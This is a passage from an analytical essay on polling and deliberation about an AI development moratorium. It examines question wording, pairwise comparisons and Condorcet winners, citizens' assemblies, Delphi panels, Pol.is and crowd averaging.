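ITIF accuses Blue Rose of selective reporting but reports selectively itself. It says Blue Rose buried an even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about the future development of AI, while leading with the 69% who think AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. But both figures appear on the same slide, and the 69% isn't in the summary. ITIF also doesn't mention another question on that slide, about AI's long-term impact on "society as a whole", on which 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic.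 As in Second Raven's interviews, people were more pessimistic when they had society in mind.

Only one of Blue Rose's questions, a neutral one about pace, bears directly on slowing AI. In response, 57% said "too fast", six points fewer than Pew found the following month. If Blue Rose were inflating alarm about AI, its figure would probably have been higher than Pew's.

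## Choosing the options offered and finding the preferred one

Two fairly worded questions about the same moratorium can produce opposite majorities. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, respondents preferred a temporary ban to no regulation, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban, both by wide margins.

### One ban and two rivals

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of all three policies. Under "No regulation", users of AI models would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and AI companies would face no additional rules. Under "Ban", building systems more powerful than today's "would be made illegal for the time being", and companies could go ahead only once further research had proved such systems safe. Under "Regulatory guardrails", which the Institute also calls mandatory standards, companies would have to adopt safety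 and security measures for their most advanced models, with guardrails against extreme risks such as people using AI to make bioweapons and AI "evading human control".

Voters saw two policies at a time and could answer "not sure". The table gives support for the first policy in each pairing, then the second.

| Pairing | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
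| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% | 74% to 8% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% | 60% to 17% |
| Standards or ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% | 66% to 19% |

Each voter seems to have answered all three questions. If so, at least 42% picked the ban over no regulation but did not pick it over standards. The AI Policy Institute concludes that support for the ban looks more like a rejection of unregulated AI than a call for prohibition. That is probably right about most of these voters, but they would still want the ban to pass if Congress had to choose between it and no regulation. To tell which result applies, a legislator needs to know what will happen if the ban fails. Many Americans expect weak rules. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half believe companies will develop "Expert-level AI" with minimal safeguards.

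### Why standards did so well

The Institute described standards as if they would work and have no drawbacks. Its report says that the central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording of these three questions contains no argument against standards. The questions did not tell voters about delays, higher prices or the possibility that the guardrails would fail.

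Other questions in the survey did include objections. When voters read that a formal safety review could create red tape and slow innovation, 65% still supported it and 19% opposed it. So standards would probably still beat no regulation if the question mentioned their costs. Their 45-point lead over the ban is less secure, because supporters of a ban would object that nobody yet knows how to make such guardrails reliable. According to the Institute's own report, academics treat reliable shutdown as an open problem.

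The 66% may well include two kinds of voter. Those who believed the description would have expected standards to keep AI under human control while still allowing next year's models, so they would have had little reason to choose the ban. Others might have read the standards as a strict legal requirement, which would work much like a ban on any model whose developer could not meet it.

On another question, 82% of the same 1,007 voters agreed that companies should not build AI "smarter than humans" until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8% disagreed. At least 48% must have agreed with that statement and also preferred standards to the ban. Those answers can be consistent, because the ban would also stop a slightly better chatbot that is nowhere near smarter than humans. Some of the agreement may also come from the question's format, since it offered no alternative policy and some people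 agree with almost any statement.

A campaigner could cite the 82% as support for a moratorium and an opponent could cite the 21%, and both would be quoting the survey accurately. To settle the argument, the Institute would have to ask respondents to choose between mandatory standards and a halt that applies only to smarter-than-human AI.

### The Institute's own interests

The AI Policy Institute is a tax-exempt non-profit that describes its research and polling as independent. It writes its own questions, and its announcements keep returning to the same policy. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports that voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails to no regulation by 81% to 6%. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* says that 80% preferred mandated standards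 when they saw four approaches. (It also says that 24% preferred a non-restrictive approach, so the two figures can't come from one question that allowed a single answer.)

An organisation with that message has a reason to describe standards favourably. But the Institute published the full wording, so anyone can check how it described them.

Its report is less careful about the ban, which the charts call an "outright ban" although the text says it was explicitly temporary. Voters never saw the label, so it can't have changed their answers, but someone who sees only the chart will think they rejected a permanent prohibition. Democrats and Republicans differed by 17 points on the choice between a ban and no regulation, yet the report names export controls, where they differed by 11 points, as the widest partisan gap in the study. The two groups largely agreed about standards, but disagreed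 much more about what to do if standards were not available.

### The option that beats every other

An option that beats each of the others in one-to-one comparisons is called a Condorcet winner. In the Institute's survey, mandatory standards are the Condorcet winner overall and within each party. The ban comes second, beating only the option of no regulation.

Standards would probably also have won a single question listing all three policies. At least 44% of voters must have chosen standards both times. If voters answered consistently, the ban was the favourite of at most 21%, and no regulation was the favourite of at most 8%.

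A Condorcet winner can do poorly when people can pick only one option. Suppose 40% of respondents prefer a ban, 35% no regulation and 25% standards, and the two larger groups both put standards second. Standards would come last in such a poll, and a newspaper would report that the ban was the most popular policy. Yet head to head, standards would beat the ban by 60% to 40% and no regulation by 65% to 35%.

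The AI Policy Institute's questions on data centres produced closer results. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports how voters compared three policies for their own community, two at a time: new data centres without AI rules, new data centres with AI guardrails, and no new data centres. Voters preferred guardrails to no rules by 73% to 6%, and no new data centres to data centres without rules by 57% to 21%. The closest result was between data centres with guardrails, chosen by 47%, and no new data centres, chosen by 38%.

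Guardrails were again the Condorcet winner, but they did not win a majority, and their lead was only slightly larger than chance could produce. Democrats split 44% to 44% and independents 42% to 41%, so nearly all the lead came from Republicans. The guardrails in this version also covered worker retraining, which may have attracted votes from people with no interest in AI safety.

Some groups have no Condorcet winner at all. Imagine that respondents rank the three AI policies like this:

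| Share of respondents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Ban | Standards | No regulation |
| 33% | Standards | No regulation | Ban |
| 32% | No regulation | Ban | Standards |

The founder of a small AI company could hold the ranking in the bottom row, though it may look odd. Her first choice is no rules. Her second is a moratorium that stops everybody, and standards come last because she expects the biggest companies to write them and use them to shut her out.

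In this example, the ban beats standards by 67% to 33%, standards beat no regulation by 68% to 32%, and no regulation beats the ban by 65% to 35%. These results form a cycle, so the group has no overall favourite even though every respondent has a sensible ranking. By choosing which single comparison to run, a pollster could report that about two-thirds of people preferred the policy she favoured.

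A legislature that votes in rounds has a similar problem. If it votes first between standards and no regulation, and then between the winner and the ban, the ban wins. If it votes first between the ban and standards, the option of no regulation wins. In a cycle of three, the option that enters last always wins, so the person who sets the order of the votes decides the result.

The Institute's results rule out a cycle among its own three options, because standards lost to neither of the others. A fourth option, such as a halt that begins once China signs a treaty, might still create a cycle by beating standards and losing to the ban. A pollster would need to compare every pair to be sure. Three options make three pairs, but six make 15 and 21 make 210. The pollster could instead ask people to rank the options, which gives every comparison at once, but few respondents can sensibly rank more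 than a handful.

### Slowing, stopping and the middle option

The CBS News poll of September 2026 separated people who want AI to slow down from the very few who want it to stop. Someone who wants a two-year halt to training larger models fits neither group well, so the poll is weak evidence about a limited moratorium. It did find that more people wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it.

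Slowing down is the middle option between stopping and carrying on, and people who are unsure often choose the middle option. The AI Policy Institute's question about state laws shows how either side can count supporters of a popular middle option as its own. Half of voters said that states should be able to regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% said that states should be free to set their own rules, and 16% said that states should not regulate AI. The Institute added the first two groups and reported that 70% want states to keep some authority. An opponent could add the first and last groups and report that 66% don't want states to regulate AI once Congress passes a law.

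### Several headlines from 39 votes

Longer scales allow more of these combinations. In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, Denkenberger (2025) asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum to place themselves on a scale with 21 positions, from subsidies for superintelligence everywhere, with no regulations, to never building AGI. Only 39 people voted, and Denkenberger warned that they might not be typical of the movement. The numbers of voters below are calculated from the percentages he published.

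| Position | Share | Voters | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 | 5 |
| Pause now in some form | 26% | 10 | 15 |
| Pause at a trigger | 21% | 8 | 23 |
| Other regulation | 31% | 12 | 35 |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 | 37 |
| Accelerate in a safer US lab | 5% | 2 | 39 |

The median of the 39 votes is the 20th, which in this table is for a pause at a trigger, so one headline could be that the typical forum user would pause AI if it crossed a danger threshold. The largest category is other regulation, so another could be that the most popular policy is regulation without a pause. A campaigner might prefer to add the first two rows and report that about 39% want to pause now or never build AGI. Someone trying to show agreement could report that 90% want at least some restrictions.

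Which category is largest depends heavily on how Denkenberger grouped the answers. If he had combined pauses now with pauses at a trigger, a pause would have been the most popular policy, with 18 votes. "Other regulation" ranges from voluntary safety commitments by companies to restricting AI to a few people. It also seems to include a ban on training above a certain size, which is what many participants in the 2023 debate meant by a pause. Some of the 12 people who chose it may therefore support what others would call a moratorium.

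The median is uncertain too, because the table does not follow the order of the original scale. Denkenberger placed the three trigger pauses (the triggers being mass unemployment, a major disaster, and AI greatly speeding up AI research) at positions 10, 14 and 17, with other kinds of regulation between them. On the full scale, the middle vote is the fifth strictest of the 20 votes between positions 8 and 17, so it could be for either a trigger pause or strict regulation. Denkenberger's description of the median voter is consistent with both.

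Some voters said their position on the scale did not express their view. One had chosen moderate regulation before noticing that he would also support a pause after a major disaster or mass unemployment. Another voted at the strict end to stress that AI must slow down enough, but said he was not calling for a total shutdown. The summary probably includes him among the five who never want AGI. Matthew Barnett, who had also taken part in the 2023 debate, chose no regulation and no subsidy for the time being, but expected to want liability rules once AI agents became much better.

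### When the median option wins

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median option is also the Condorcet winner if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options fit on a line and each respondent likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction.

The forum votes show why it holds, if the rows of the table are treated as positions on a line. In a vote between a pause at a trigger and a pause now, the trigger would win by 24 to 15. It would get the votes of the eight people who like it best and the 16 who want something milder, because a pause now is even further from what those 16 want. Against other regulation, the trigger would win by 23 to 16, with its own eight votes and those of the 15 stricter voters. The largest category would therefore lose to the median one. The trigger would do at least as well against more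 distant options.

Single-peaked preferences are plausible when the options are different lengths of pause. In the comments on his poll, Denkenberger supposes that AI carries a 10% existential risk if developers build it now, and that other causes add 0.1% a year until they do. Ten years of delay would add about one percentage point of other risk, so the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from AI to below 9%. If safety research halved the AI risk every decade, the total risk would be about 6% after ten years of delay, 4.5% after 20, 4.3% after 30 and 4.6% after 40. A respondent with those estimates would want a pause of around 30 years, and would like other lengths less the further they were from 30.

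*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* presents a model in which a compromise between no pause and a full-length one gains nothing. Someone who accepts that model could instead rank twelve months first, no pause second and six months last. The small-company founder also ranks the middle option last. Preferences over three options can be single-peaked only if there is at least one option that nobody ranks last, which then goes in the middle. In the cycle described above, every option is somebody's last choice, so no order makes the preferences single-peaked.

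### Voting on each option separately

A pollster can let people judge each option separately instead of arranging the options on a single scale. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* did this on LessWrong, a discussion site where many users call themselves rationalists. It listed the same 21 policies as separate comments, and readers could agree or disagree with as many as they liked. About 30 people took part.

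Voters most strongly supported pausing now if the whole world did so. They also strongly supported making AI progress very slow, pausing after a major disaster, and pausing if AI greatly accelerated its own development. They moderately supported shutting AI down for decades, and gave almost no support to a pause by one country, a pause because of mass unemployment, or a ban on AI agents. They strongly opposed never building AGI.

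A global pause and a unilateral pause are next to each other on the 21-point scale. Denkenberger's summary of the Effective Altruism Forum votes counts both as pausing now "in some form", so his 26% doesn't show how many people would want their country to go first. On LessWrong, a global pause was the most popular policy and a unilateral pause had hardly any support. Voters there preferred even a shutdown lasting decades to a unilateral pause, though the shutdown is stricter on the scale. The scale mixes up how strict a pause is with who takes part in it, and people who fear losing a race care a great deal about who takes part.

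Voting on each option separately also shows opposition that a single choice hides. Five people on the Effective Altruism Forum chose never building AGI, but the other 34 couldn't show whether they mildly disliked that policy or found it appalling. On LessWrong, they could have voted against it.

But separate votes don't show which policy people would choose if they had to pick one. According to the LessWrong post, voters seemed to agree with policies they thought were good "even if not sufficient", so someone who wanted a global halt could also have voted for heavy regulation. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll has the same limitation, because support for heavy regulation (73%) overlapped with support for an immediate pause (64%). If the overlap was 37%, the minimum possible, 36% accepted only regulation and 27% accepted only the pause. The pause would still win a direct vote if two-thirds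 of the people who accepted both preferred it.

Polls about goals can hide similar conflicts. According to the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. At least three in ten must have rated both goals that highly. The ratings don't show which goal those people would give up if a moratorium protected one at the expense of the other.

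### Who writes the list

The winner of a poll is only the most popular of the options offered. The AI Policy Institute's poll left out a joint halt with China, a ban on superintelligence alone, and a halt followed by standards, the last of which is roughly what the Sanders–Casar bill proposes for advanced AI. A voter who wanted a ban first and standards afterwards had to choose between the two.

Even a list of 21 options may leave out the one a respondent prefers. Denkenberger listed six kinds of acceleration, which received two votes in total, but did not include a pause once AI reaches the level of AGI. A supporter of Plan A, which would pause AI when it matches top human experts, could not choose that exact position. The six acceleration options also shift the midpoint of the scale to position 11, a ban on large training runs, so someone who considers herself a moderate and votes near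 the middle may end up supporting a kind of moratorium. Without the acceleration options, the midpoint would be a pause after a major disaster.

In a poll that allows only one choice, whoever writes the list can also make a policy look less popular by splitting it into several versions. Suppose 60% of people want a halt of some kind and 40% want standards. A single halt option would win by 60% to 40%. If the pollster instead offers a six-month halt, a five-year halt and a permanent ban, and each attracts 20%, standards will come first with 40%. An opponent of a moratorium could split the halt option this way, and a supporter could do the same to standards. One-to-one comparisons don't have this problem, as long as people rank the policies consistently.

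A pollster who wants both sides to accept the result could ask a group that supports a moratorium and a group that opposes it to write one option each. The groups could then check each other's descriptions, including what they say about each policy's drawbacks, and the pollster could add an option for what will happen if no new law passes. She could run a small trial in which respondents can write in a missing policy. If many of them wanted a halt that applied only if China joined, she could add that option before the main survey. In the main survey, she could ask respondents to compare every pair of options in random order, then publish all the results.

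## Informing respondents before they answer

A fair list of options doesn't help a respondent who doesn't know what the options would do. She may make up an answer, or give a firm one because she wrongly believes that a pause would switch off her chatbot. Some researchers therefore inform people before asking them to decide. They want to learn what people would conclude after hearing the arguments, as well as what they say unprompted.

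A poll taken before respondents learn about an issue can differ from one taken afterward without either being wrong. Suppose 60% of adults support a two-year halt when a pollster calls, but only 45% support it after a weekend of hearing about its benefits and drawbacks. A senator can learn from the first poll how her voters feel this week, and get some idea from the second of how they might feel after a long public argument, provided that the weekend resembled one.

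### A briefing inside the questionnaire

The cheapest method is to put the information in the survey itself. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* is the questionnaire for a survey of 1,202 US adults that the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland ran from 30 July to 7 August 2025. Respondents first read what AI can do and why it worries people. They then read a proposal to make new AI programs pass safety and bias tests before anyone could use them for decisions about things like loans, jobs and medical cover. Next they rated how convincing they found five arguments for the proposal and five against, alternating between the two sides. Finally they read the proposal again, rated how acceptable it was from 0 to 10, and said whether they favoured it.

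Most people found both sides convincing. Each supporting argument convinced between 77% and 84% of respondents, and each opposing one between 59% and 69%. At least 53% must have been convinced by both the story of a faulty fraud detector that cost people their wages and the warning that federal officials would build their own bias into the tests. In the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. Some of that support was lukewarm, since only 70% rated the proposal above "just tolerable", the midpoint of the scale.

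None of the survey's six proposals was a moratorium. Respondents read that some experts fear AI could become uncontrollable and that others find this exaggerated. The Program told them it would return to such long-term concerns, but then asked about tests, audits, training data, deepfakes and autonomous weapons. The tests would restrict which programs companies could put into use, without stopping anyone from training a larger model. An argument for caution "even if it means slowing down some innovation" convinced 84% of respondents, but 60% were also convinced that such caution would hurt innovation and deprive people of the benefits of AI.

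In the result most useful to the moratorium debate, 74% of respondents supported a treaty to ban weapons that fire without a human decision, with inspections by a UN agency. They had first read the argument that countries or terrorists who refused to sign, or who cheated, would gain an advantage, and 60% found it convincing. At least a third of respondents therefore accepted the argument and still wanted the treaty. Opponents of an AI moratorium make the same argument about China. But a weapons treaty wouldn't delay any medical discoveries, so support for a halt to AI development might be more fragile.

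The survey can't show how much the briefing changed people's minds, because the Program didn't ask for their opinions beforehand or put the same questions to a group that hadn't read it. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports on an ordinary poll from the same month, in which 68% wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure public safety. That is 11 points below support for the tests, but the two policies are too different to compare. Asking a random half of the sample the questions without the briefing would have measured its effect.

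A briefing can also push people in one direction. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, experts from each side checked that the briefing was balanced and that the arguments were the strongest available. Even so, supporters of the tests could point to people whom software had wrongly accused of fraud or denied medical treatment, while opponents spoke in general terms about lost benefits. The opponents may have had no equally vivid cases, in which case the imbalance reflects the evidence. With a moratorium on superintelligence, both sides would rely mainly on forecasts. Giving each side the same number of arguments wouldn't make a briefing fair if one side's forecasts were much better founded, and the expert reviewers would probably disagree about whether they were.

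Twenty minutes of reading also discourages people from taking part. The response rate was 7.9%, and the Program removed respondents who rushed, skipped more than half of the main questions, or claimed to have won an Olympic gold medal in the past week. These checks are sensible, but the remaining respondents are probably more patient than the public they represent.

### Deliberative polls

In the late 1980s the political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, in which respondents discuss a subject as well as read about it. Researchers recruit a random sample, ask for its opinions and send out balanced briefing materials. Participants then meet in small groups with a moderator, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the original questionnaire again.

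Opinions may also change because of something in the news, so the better studies add a control group. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes a forum for Meta in which about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey deliberated. About 1,000 others answered both questionnaires without taking part. If an AI accident between the questionnaires raised support for a pause from 50% to 57% in the control group, while support among participants rose from 50% to 62%, the deliberation would account for about five of the participants' 12 points.

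The recent American polls of this kind were about narrower matters. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, plus control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. The law doesn't deal with superintelligence or generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

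A month later the lab brought together 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that plan and act for their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion they were open to the riskier uses if, for example, users had to approve an action before the agent completed it. The lab ran the forum with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies, and outside organisations vetted the briefing for balance. But the organisers asked how companies should develop and deploy agents, which assumes they will. A participant who thought nobody should build agents could say so in her group, but had no obvious way to register that view in the results.

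### A citizens' assembly on AI

A citizens' assembly also starts with a random draw, but its members write recommendations together and vote on them. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes in detail one that met for four days in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva.

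The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses and received 734 completed questionnaires. Of the respondents, 177 were willing and able to attend all four days, or about one for every 40 letters sent. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers in a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and politics. The volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right. The lottery corrected some of this, but it couldn't correct for whatever other traits make people want to spend two weekends discussing AI.

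Members heard from experts and two national politicians, chose five issues and agreed on 20 proposals, voting where they had to choose. They asked for a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They did not propose a pause. In the earlier questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and the members wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". Nobody asked them to vote on a moratorium, so its absence from the list doesn't show that they would have rejected one.

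Members reported viewing AI more favourably at the end. There was no control group, but four days of meetings seem a more likely cause than anything in the news. It is harder to say whether the change was due to better information. A professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory lecture, and one of the proposals is for lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example. The members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. They may have been right, but people have trouble noticing when an argument has been left out.

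Different speakers might well have moved them the other way. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a Harvard audience that was already worried heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the 89 people who answered both surveys gave a median estimate of the risk of 70%. An assembly that opened with that book would probably not have prioritized asking for research funds.

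The closest precedent for asking ordinary residents about a moratorium comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city was arguing over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different species. The city council asked for a halt of several months, and the city appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a nun and an engineer. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts how, after months of hearings, the board let the research continue under safeguards much like those scientists had already recommended. Observer credits these clear rules with attracting biotechnology companies to the city, although they would surely have wanted to be near Harvard and MIT anyway. The halt gave the board time to think. If an AI assembly took as long while development continued, its briefing might be out of date before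 it finished.

Assemblies are also expensive. British Columbia spent about 5.5 million Canadian dollars on a 2004 assembly about its voting system. DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes assemblies, counts more than 1,000 of them worldwide but acknowledges that they are slow, need a lot of resources and are hard to scale up. Automated moderators could reduce the cost, and *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an online, AI-assisted moderator can produce some of the same effects as meeting in person. In an assembly on whether to halt AI, some participants might object to an AI moderator.

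### What discussion does to opinions

People's opinions tend to move closer together when they talk to each other. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups discussed policies after preparing in one of three ways. The gap between each group's most extreme opinions shrank in all three conditions, and shrank most when participants had prepared with an AI system that helped them reflect on their views. Participants may have heard good reasons to change their minds, or they may have disliked disagreeing with the rest of the group.

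Some evidence suggests that reasons matter. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that when people voiced support for a position, their group's opinion tended to shift that way, and that the link was stronger when they justified the position well. Novel arguments did not strengthen the link. A confident and articulate member could still mislead a group, because a well-justified argument can have a false premise.

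Discussion can also make a group more extreme if its members agree from the start. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this effect, known as group polarisation, in debates about climate change. Group polarisation is one reason to choose participants by lot. In late 2025 the campaign group Project Save the World held a five-week inquiry into AI among its own members, which Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents as a good example of how citizens' assemblies work. The members may have learned a great deal, but any conclusions they reached about stopping AI would be weak evidence of what a cross-section of the public would think.

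### The Delphi method

When experts meet, a junior researcher may hesitate to contradict a famous one. In the 1950s researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, devised the Delphi method to avoid this. The experts never meet, and nobody knows who gave which answer.

Suppose a facilitator asks 20 specialists how likely China would be to comply with a five-year limit on training runs. Their first answers range from 5% to 80%, with a median of 30%. She sends everyone the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the reasons people gave, without names. One specialist thinks inspectors could easily find large data centres, while another explains how a company might spread its training over many small ones. Everyone answers again, and those who stay far from the median say why. The facilitator repeats this until the answers stop changing, usually after two to four rounds.

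In an early RAND experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple US arms production. Their first estimates differed by a factor of about 100 and their last by a factor of about two, but nobody could check whether they had converged on the right answer.

A better measure of success is whether the answers are stable and the reasons are recorded. If half the panel settles near 10% and the other half near 70%, the facilitator has learned that the available arguments won't resolve the disagreement. She should publish both clusters, because a median of 40% would describe almost nobody's view.

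Anonymity removes the pressure of rank, but everyone can still see the median, and moving towards it is the easiest way to avoid writing another explanation. People who are tired of defending an unpopular answer may also quit. If 12 of 20 experts favour a halt and five of the other eight drop out, support rises from 60% to 80% without anyone changing their mind. The facilitator should therefore report how the people who left had answered. The method is cheap, but it needs weeks or months of attention from busy people. The 272 specialists in the 2026 study described earlier gave it that time, but they were ranking AI risks rather than judging a moratorium.

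### Pol.is

In all these procedures the organisers write the questions, but Pol.is, a free online tool, lets participants write them. Anyone can submit a short statement, and everyone else can agree, disagree or pass. Participants cannot reply to statements, which prevents arguments.

The software records each person's votes as a row of numbers, such as 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It uses these rows to place people on a two-dimensional map, with those who vote alike close together, and then groups them by position. To find statements that every group accepts, it multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, with a small correction for groups that have cast few votes.

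Suppose a poll includes 80 people who are worried about AI and 20 who are not. If 90% of the worried group and 10% of the others agree with "Stop all large training runs now", it has 74 supporters. If 70% of each group agree with "Require independent tests before release", it has 70. A simple count therefore favours the halt. The software instead multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the halt and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for the tests, so it would highlight the tests as common ground. This is useful to a mediator, but it also gives 20 people something close to a veto and favours bland statements that offend no one.

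In the early results of *LessWrong Poll on AGI*, the tool identified two large groups of voters, who disagreed mainly about whether AGI was more likely than not to arrive before 2040. The group that expected it by then agreed that testing the most advanced new models in secure environments was a near-term priority. The other group agreed that the chance of an AI takeover was below 15%. Most voters agreed that companies or universities would probably build AGI before any government did. None of the results was about a moratorium, but they suggest that a briefing for these voters should cover forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

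The groups were unstable. One commenter saw five of them merge into two, and another sided with "Group A" and then found that the software had swapped the labels. The post doesn't give the number of voters, so a few new arrivals may have been enough to change the groups. As in any open online poll, people chose whether to take part, and early voters could easily miss statements added later. Participants also learned about the subject only from each other's statements.

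Pol.is works better for preparing a discussion than for replacing one. The Taiwanese civic project vTaiwan used it to collect opinions on AI regulation, then held a workshop on 20 December 2024. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports how participants' views on five statements changed. Only 30% changed their answer on whether to leave AI's effects on industry to the market, which suggests that their opinions were fairly settled.

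### Considered opinion or actual opinion

After a group has deliberated, its opinion may no longer match the public's. Supporters of deliberation see that difference as the purpose of the exercise. Fishkin argues that a deliberative poll shows what people would think if they had the time and information to consider an issue properly, and that this deserves more weight than their answers to an ordinary poll.

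Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, apply this idea to a slowdown. They argue that AI companies and governments would each do better by slowing down together, but that each fears the others will race ahead. Their proposed solution is reliable inspection and a witness whom all sides trust. They suggest a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of the companies and national governments. An assembly of 100 people that matched the world's population would have about 17 Chinese members and four Americans. It is hard to imagine the US government leaving such a decision to them, but a clear verdict might still make it easier for the US and Chinese governments to start negotiating.

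*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) makes a more modest proposal, in which a council of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three of the documents that set out how AI models should behave. The US government would then make adopting one of the three a condition of federal contracts. Before choosing, the members would receive three months of training, with materials from experts in government and industry. Critics of the AI industry would probably want a say in those materials too.

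The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that the rest of the public should not defer to such groups. In her view, people who follow an assembly's verdict without hearing its reasons are deferring blindly, just as they would to any other elite. They did not choose the members and can't vote them out. After weeks of study the members are also no longer typical citizens, which weakens their claim to speak for everyone else.

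Citizens' assemblies have a mixed record of predicting what the wider public will accept. In Ireland, 64% of an assembly's members voted to allow abortion for any reason, and in 2018 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. In British Columbia, an assembly voted by 146 to 7 for a new electoral system. In a referendum the next year, 58% of voters agreed, short of the 60% the government required. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39% did.

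Considered opinion is the better guide to a moratorium's terms. Most people have never thought about how large a training run should be before it needs approval, and a briefed group can at least weigh the options. Actual opinion matters more for whether a moratorium would last, because a halt of ten or twenty years would have to survive several elections in which almost no voters had been briefed. Actual opinion is also closer to the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for, which a briefed group of forty can't supply if millions of people disagree with them.

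A government that found 70% support among briefed citizens and 40% among everyone else would have reason to explain the policy before passing a law. If the figures were reversed, it could probably win a vote on a moratorium but should worry about how long the support would survive a public debate. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman once suggested narrowing the gap with a Deliberation Day, when the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election, but no country has tried it.

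## Averaging numerical estimates

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people how many years a halt to larger AI training runs should last to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible. The argument for averaging their answers is that each one is the truth plus an error, and errors in opposite directions offset each other. If the best length is five years, one respondent may say two because she underestimates how long safety research takes, while another says eight because he overestimates it, and their average is exactly right. Errors rarely cancel exactly, but the error in the average shrinks as more people answer. If individuals are typically off by five years, and their errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, the average of 100 people will typically be off by six months and the average of 1,000 by about two months.

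In the famous example, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess an ox's weight after slaughter, with prizes for the best guesses. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards, and his *Vox Populi* (1907) reports that the middle one of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, while the ox weighed 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and found copying errors. The middle guess was actually 1,208 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,197, which was also the mean of all the guesses.

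Galton thought the average competitor was about as fit to judge the ox's weight as the average voter is to judge most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that many competitors probably entered such contests often and corrected their guesses from experience, so the crowd was made up of experts. Galton replied that about 800 people were too many to be mostly experts. The cards asked for a name and address but no occupation, so neither man could prove his point.

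Whoever was right, respondents to a poll about AI have fewer advantages than the people at the show. They win no prize for accuracy, and they have never seen a halt to AI development end and learned whether it was long enough. Galton also stressed that passion and oratory had not influenced the guesses, but both had influenced opinions on AI by the autumn of 2026.

### Disagreement and the error of the average

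One part of the case for averaging needs no assumptions about independence. For any set of estimates,

(error of the average)² = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Suppose three people estimate how many months the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up if American companies stopped. They say 1, 4 and 10, and the answer turns out to be 6. Their errors are 5, 2 and 4 months, so the average squared error is (25 + 4 + 16) ÷ 3 = 15. Their average estimate is 5, and the variance around it is (16 + 1 + 25) ÷ 3 = 14. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 15 − 14 = 1, which is the squared error of the average estimate, since 5 is one month short of 6.

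A variance can't be negative, so the squared error of the average estimate is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates. The average estimate can still be far from the truth. If the answer had been 12 months, the average squared error would have been 63 and the squared error of the average 49, and the estimate of 10 months would have been much closer.

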